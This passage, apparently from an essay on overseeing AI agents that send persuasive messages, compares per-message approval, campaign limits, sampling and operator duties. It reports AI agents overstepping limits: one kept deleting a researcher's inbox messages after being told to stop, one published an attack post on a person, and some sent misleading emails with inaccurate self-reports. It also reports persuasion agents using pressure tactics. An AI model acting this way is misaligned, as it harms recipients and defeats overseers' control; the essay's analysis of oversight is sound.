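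This is a good objection to labelling all AI-written text, but a weak one to rules about contact. Consent and opt-out rules can apply to every caller, regardless of opinion. In *Rowan v. Post Office* (1970), a case about unwanted mail, the Supreme Court wrote that "no one has a right to press even 'good' ideas on an unwilling recipient". The householders had already objected to the mail, so the case supports opt-out rules more clearly than a general requirement of consent. In 2020, however, the Court left in place the TCPA's ban on automated calls to mobile phones. It struck down only an exception for collecting government debts, because that exception favoured one kind of speech.

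The EU's exemption for reviewed text also answers part of the objection. People who check an AI-written article and publish it under their own name don't have to label it, so the rule mainly affects text that nobody has taken responsibility for. The exemption is less useful to anonymous writers, who must either identify themselves as responsible or label the text, unless they are writing in a purely personal capacity.

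Companies object more to the cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments were "more cosmetic than real". The European Parliament, in *AI Act* (2026), says that the changes help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo may be right about high-risk systems, but most sales agents are not high-risk. The main new requirement for them is to disclose that they are AI, which takes one line in an email. The provider has to build in this disclosure, so a bakery that uses such an agent does not need a lawyer to write it.

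Proper review costs more, especially for small publishers. They can avoid it by using a label, though readers may stop noticing labels if they are everywhere. The Commission recognises this problem and wants disclosures to suit their context. EPIC, a privacy group that supports stricter rules for AI calls, also accepts that the risk varies, and points out that many calls with an AI voice just remind people of medical appointments. A rule that treated such a reminder like a call that uses a cloned voice to ask for money would impose costs for little benefit.

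The damages for calls without consent are harsh, and they give class-action lawyers a reason to look for technical mistakes. But because the total rises with the number of people a company calls without permission, the damages restore some of the limit that existed when each call took human effort, and a company can avoid them by asking first.

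## Proposals for human oversight of automated messages

The law rarely requires a person to read a message before an AI agent sends it, so operators mostly decide for themselves how closely to watch. Some researchers and companies want a person to approve every message. Others would have a person approve a campaign with fixed limits, or read a sample of messages and stop the system if something is wrong. A more radical proposal is not to build the most autonomous agents. People who approve long queues of requests miss many of the bad ones, and spot checks do little to prevent any particular harm, so the best arrangement depends on how much damage one bad message can do.

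### Approving every message

In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) built agents that asked simulated people to donate to charity. Their best agent chose from a list of 31 techniques, including time pressure and appeals to emotion. It got a promise to donate in 83% of conversations, compared with 55% for an agent without the list. Among simulated people who started out firmly against donating, the success rate rose from 8% to 50%.

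Nozue and colleagues regard that last result as a cause for concern and consider human approval necessary for any real-world use, especially in sensitive areas. An operator would read and approve each message before the agent sent it, so that "final accountability rests with a human". This would be the last of three safeguards, after a model trained to avoid manipulative content and a separate program that checks for excessive pressure or vulnerable targets. The researchers did not test the approval step.

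The argument for having a person approve each message is still strong. Nobody can recall an email once a stranger has read it, and approval is the only one of these proposals that lets a person stop each bad message before it arrives. It also has a person decide whether to take up the recipient's time, as Willison wanted after the AI Village emails. But approval prevents harm only if the person notices what is wrong.

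### How well people review

Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

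Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't risking their own files, so ordinary users may be more careful. But even if ordinary users rejected three times as many, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

An experiment with doctors is closer to the case of persuasive messages, because the reviewers were reading messages addressed to people. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct the errors adequately. All but one sent at least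 one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. They were trained professionals with only 18 drafts to read, far fewer than the 10,000 that a reviewer of automated messages might face.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output, even against contrary evidence. Training doesn't remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Doctors who could consult unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice had planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. Experience helps somewhat more. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues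 in which radiologists read mammograms. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answers. In *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in medical notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor checking such a note can often remember what the patient said, but Sam, the salesperson in the payroll example, has never spoken to Dana and can't tell from the email whether two bakeries near her really switched.

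Reviewers may also do better when rejecting a draft is normal. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined 1,570 drafted replies, of which clinicians had used only 132. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for the discarded ones. Clinicians may have discarded many drafts because of their style, but they evidently filtered out some errors too. They were worse at noticing omissions. For example, failures to refer an urgent case to someone else were slightly more common in the drafts they used.

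Reviewers pay less attention as volume rises, for several reasons. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described approving an agent's actions while caring only about the final result, especially when they were in a hurry or the task seemed unimportant. One participant became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that skipping checks can be a rational response to a backlog. If the model is right, reviewers let more medium-risk drafts through unread when risky drafts become more common, because the queue grows and each minute of attention becomes more valuable.

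Some people stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned approval off or otherwise let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do. The reports cover only problems, so they don't show how often approval works.

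Even a careful reviewer can miss a problem that is not in the message. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside that action. A polite email asking Dana whether she has had time to think looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that it is the sixth and that she declined after the second. An email offering her "the last place" at a demonstration is false if 400 other people received the same offer.

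### Approving a campaign with fixed limits

Claude Code users refuse 3% of the agent's individual requests but reject 39% of its plans. Users may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones. This supports having a person approve a campaign's goal, audience, claims and volume, and having software enforce those limits.

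Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a similar idea on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what its user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or publishing information. In the third group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to the participants.

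People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, about 20 percentage points more than people who set rules. The rules blocked fewer mainly because most of them sent the decision back to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the rules group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

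One of the unrequested actions was a public post announcing that the user was travelling. In the group that approved every action, 21% of people allowed it, compared with 48% of the rule-setters who were asked. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't establish this, partly because rule-setters who had chosen "never" were not asked.

Yan's results are evidence against rules that postpone the decision, but not against firm limits. The payroll company could forbid its agent from writing to more than 200 people a day, sending anyone more than three emails, or contacting anyone who has said no. These limits work because software can count recipients and check a list. They also have to operate outside the model, because an agent can ignore instructions. Yan describes an agent that a safety researcher had told to "confirm before acting".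 It began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Limits on claims are harder to enforce because software can't simply count misleading sentences, and a model that looks for them will make mistakes. Even in Yan's simpler task of sorting an agent's tools by what they do, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A stricter method is to write the factual claims in advance and let the agent choose among them. The AI Village agents could then have told charities about Heifer's endorsement only if a person had put it on the list. The emails would be less personal, but the agent could still choose the approved claim that best suited each recipient.

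### Reading a sample

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy emphasised being able to step in when it matters. The company also warns regulators against requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Some set limits beforehand, some watched the agent work, and some checked the result, depending on the risk and the time they had. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat it as a lasting preference.

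Most of this evidence comes from programming, where people can test code before releasing it. But a persuasive message has usually reached someone before a reviewer samples it. Sampling can still be useful, as a worked example shows.

Suppose a company's agent sends 10,000 messages a week and 2% of them, or 200, are misleading. Spending 30 seconds on each message takes about 83 hours, roughly a working week for two people. If the reviewers catch 80% of the misleading messages, 40 still go out. Thirty seconds is also optimistic. In one simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each drafted note, and at that speed 10,000 messages would take 750 hours.

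Now suppose that somebody reads a random sample of 300, which takes two and a half hours. If the reader recognises every misleading message, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

On average, however, the sample contains only six of the 200 misleading messages. If the reader checks the sample before the messages are sent, the other 194 still go out, and if the reader checks it afterwards, all 200 do.

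Readers won't recognise everything, so the table repeats the calculation for less attentive readers. The 30% row uses the approximate share of doctors who adequately corrected the planted errors, and the 13.6% row uses the result from Anthropic's testers. Neither group was reading sales emails, so these rows are only illustrations.

| Misleading messages that readers recognise | Still sent after full review | Found in a sample of 300 | Chance that the sample finds at least one |
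|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 6.0 | 99.8% |
| 80% | 40 | 4.8 | 99.2% |
| 30% | 140 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 13.6% | 173 | 0.8 | 56% |

Full review is clearly better at preventing individual harms, provided the readers stay alert. Sampling can reveal that the system is faulty with much less reading, and a person who reads 300 messages is more likely to stay alert than one who reads 10,000. If a change to the model raised the share of misleading messages from 2% to 6%, the average number in a sample of 300 would rise from six to 18, far more than chance would normally produce.

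A sample can contain no misleading messages even when the company has sent many. If 1% of the 10,000 messages sent in a week were misleading, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about one time in 20, and the company could find nothing wrong after misleading 100 people. Sampling is also nearly useless for catching a rare disaster. If one of the 10,000 messages falsely accuses somebody of a crime, the sample has a 3% chance of including it.

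*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper about AI-written legal documents, raises a more basic objection. It argues that each generated document is a particular piece of writing, so a judgement about one does not carry over to others and statistical methods do not apply. This is right about the individual document, since 299 honest emails don't prove that the next one is honest. But the 10,000 messages sent in a week are a fixed collection, so a random sample can be used to estimate what share of them is misleading. The estimate may no longer be valid if the model, instructions or audience changes. The paper also warns that reading a document can't reveal what it leaves out, which applies to full review as well as to sampling.

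A company could also combine the two methods by requiring approval for messages that accuse a named person, give advice about health or debt, or go to somebody it has reason to think vulnerable, and sampling the rest. If 400 of the 10,000 messages fall into those groups, reading each for three minutes takes 20 hours. The sample brings the total to 22.5 hours, about a quarter of the time needed to skim everything. Software would have to sort the messages and would miss some, but the readers would focus on the messages where a mistake is hardest to undo.

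### Not building fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, would limit which systems developers build, before any operator is involved. They rank systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next levels, the model first chooses tools, then also decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond limits set in advance.

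They argue that the risks to people grow with each level of autonomy. Errors build up over many steps, and people are more likely to trust a system when it is wrong if it is usually right. They also expect agents to spread falsehoods by tailoring them to people's current fears and posting them on several platforms. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify such risks, and prefer semi-autonomous systems that people partly control.

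This proposal would affect fewer persuasive systems than its title suggests. HubSpot's agent picks recipients and writes emails, but it uses tools and settings people provided, so it would probably count as semi-autonomous. An agent that misleads 200 people a week using only an email account probably would too. MJ Rathbun, which had its own virtual machine and could rewrite its personality file, comes closer to what Mitchell and colleagues want to prevent, but the attack on Shambaugh required only searching the web and publishing a blog post.

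How much harm an agent can do by persuasion therefore depends more on its access to an audience than on its ability to write code. The missile example also supports independent checks before an irreversible act more directly than it supports a ban on a type of software. A narrower proposal would be more useful, namely that developers should not sell persuasive agents that lack enforceable sending limits or a way for people to stop them. Many operators will never think to build these controls, but a developer can include them for everyone.

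### Duties without approval of each message

A person who reads and signs a letter knows what it says, can decide not to send it, and can retract it if it proves wrong. The recipient can reply to that person. An operator who does not approve each message still owes recipients these protections and has to provide them in other ways.

The operator has to know what the agent is sending. That means keeping a complete record of messages and recipients, having someone read a random sample of the messages, and looking at every complaint. HubSpot generates a few emails for one contact before a campaign starts, but these are not a random sample of what later goes out. The agent's own reports are not enough either, as the Heifer emails showed. Whoever reads the sample needs access to the evidence behind each claim and has to look for specific mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites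 a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran only generic checks.

Recipients also need a way to reach a person who can act on a complaint, so an address that only the agent answers isn't enough. Because Rathbun's operator was anonymous, Shambaugh had nobody to ask for a retraction.

Stopping quickly matters because sampling finds a fault only after some messages have gone out. At 10,000 messages a week, spread evenly, the agent sends about 60 an hour, slightly more than one of them misleading. If a fault appears on Friday evening and nobody looks for 60 hours, about 70 people receive a misleading message. If the agent can send the whole week's messages in an hour, all 200 misleading messages go out before anyone looks, and a stop button is useless. An operator should therefore limit how fast an agent sends messages, so that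 somebody has time to notice a fault and stop it. The stop also has to cover people already in a campaign, because a change to the agent's instructions may not affect the messages they receive.

Finally, the operator has to correct false claims, including those that nobody has complained about. If the sample includes the email in which Sam claims to have kept Thursday free for Dana, the operator can search the record of messages for similar sentences and write to everyone who received one. Even if the sample contains only six misleading messages, this search can find most of the 200 if they share a cause. The correction is another unrequested email, so it should be short and shouldn't try to sell anything. If a false claim is on a public page, the operator should correct or remove the page.

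These duties are enough for most sales emails and fundraising appeals to people who have agreed to be contacted. They don't replace consent, and they aren't enough where a correction would come too late, such as when a message tells someone to stop taking a medicine.

### Whether the duties only create a person to blame

These proposals could merely give a company someone to fire when its agent misbehaves. That person would be a moral crumple zone, like Elish's pilots. If the payroll company tells Sam to approve 10,000 emails in a 40-hour week, Sam has about 14 seconds for each. Some misleading emails will get through, and the company will have a record of Sam approving each one.

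This objection is strongest against approving every message. Nozue and colleagues want approval partly so that a human is accountable, but a signature from someone who had no time to read the message offers little protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter condition for holding people responsible, called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood the system and could influence it. Sam doesn't meet this condition, but the manager who chose the volume and turned review off probably does.

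The duties should therefore belong to the operator, which in a company means the people who control the budget and the sending limits. Anyone they delegate the work to needs enough time to do it and the authority to stop the campaign without asking permission, even if sales fall. A simple test of blame is whether doing the job properly would have changed what happened. By that test, it is fair to blame Rathbun's operator for leaving the attack online, but not Sam for missing one false sentence among thousands.

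Accountability can also make people more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the design of the software. A manager who has to answer for misleading messages has a reason to reduce the number of messages sent until reviewers are no longer too exhausted to check them properly.

An operator may meet all these duties and still mislead someone. It may then deserve little blame, but it should correct the claim and make up for any loss, because it chose to send messages that nobody had read and the recipient had no say in that choice.
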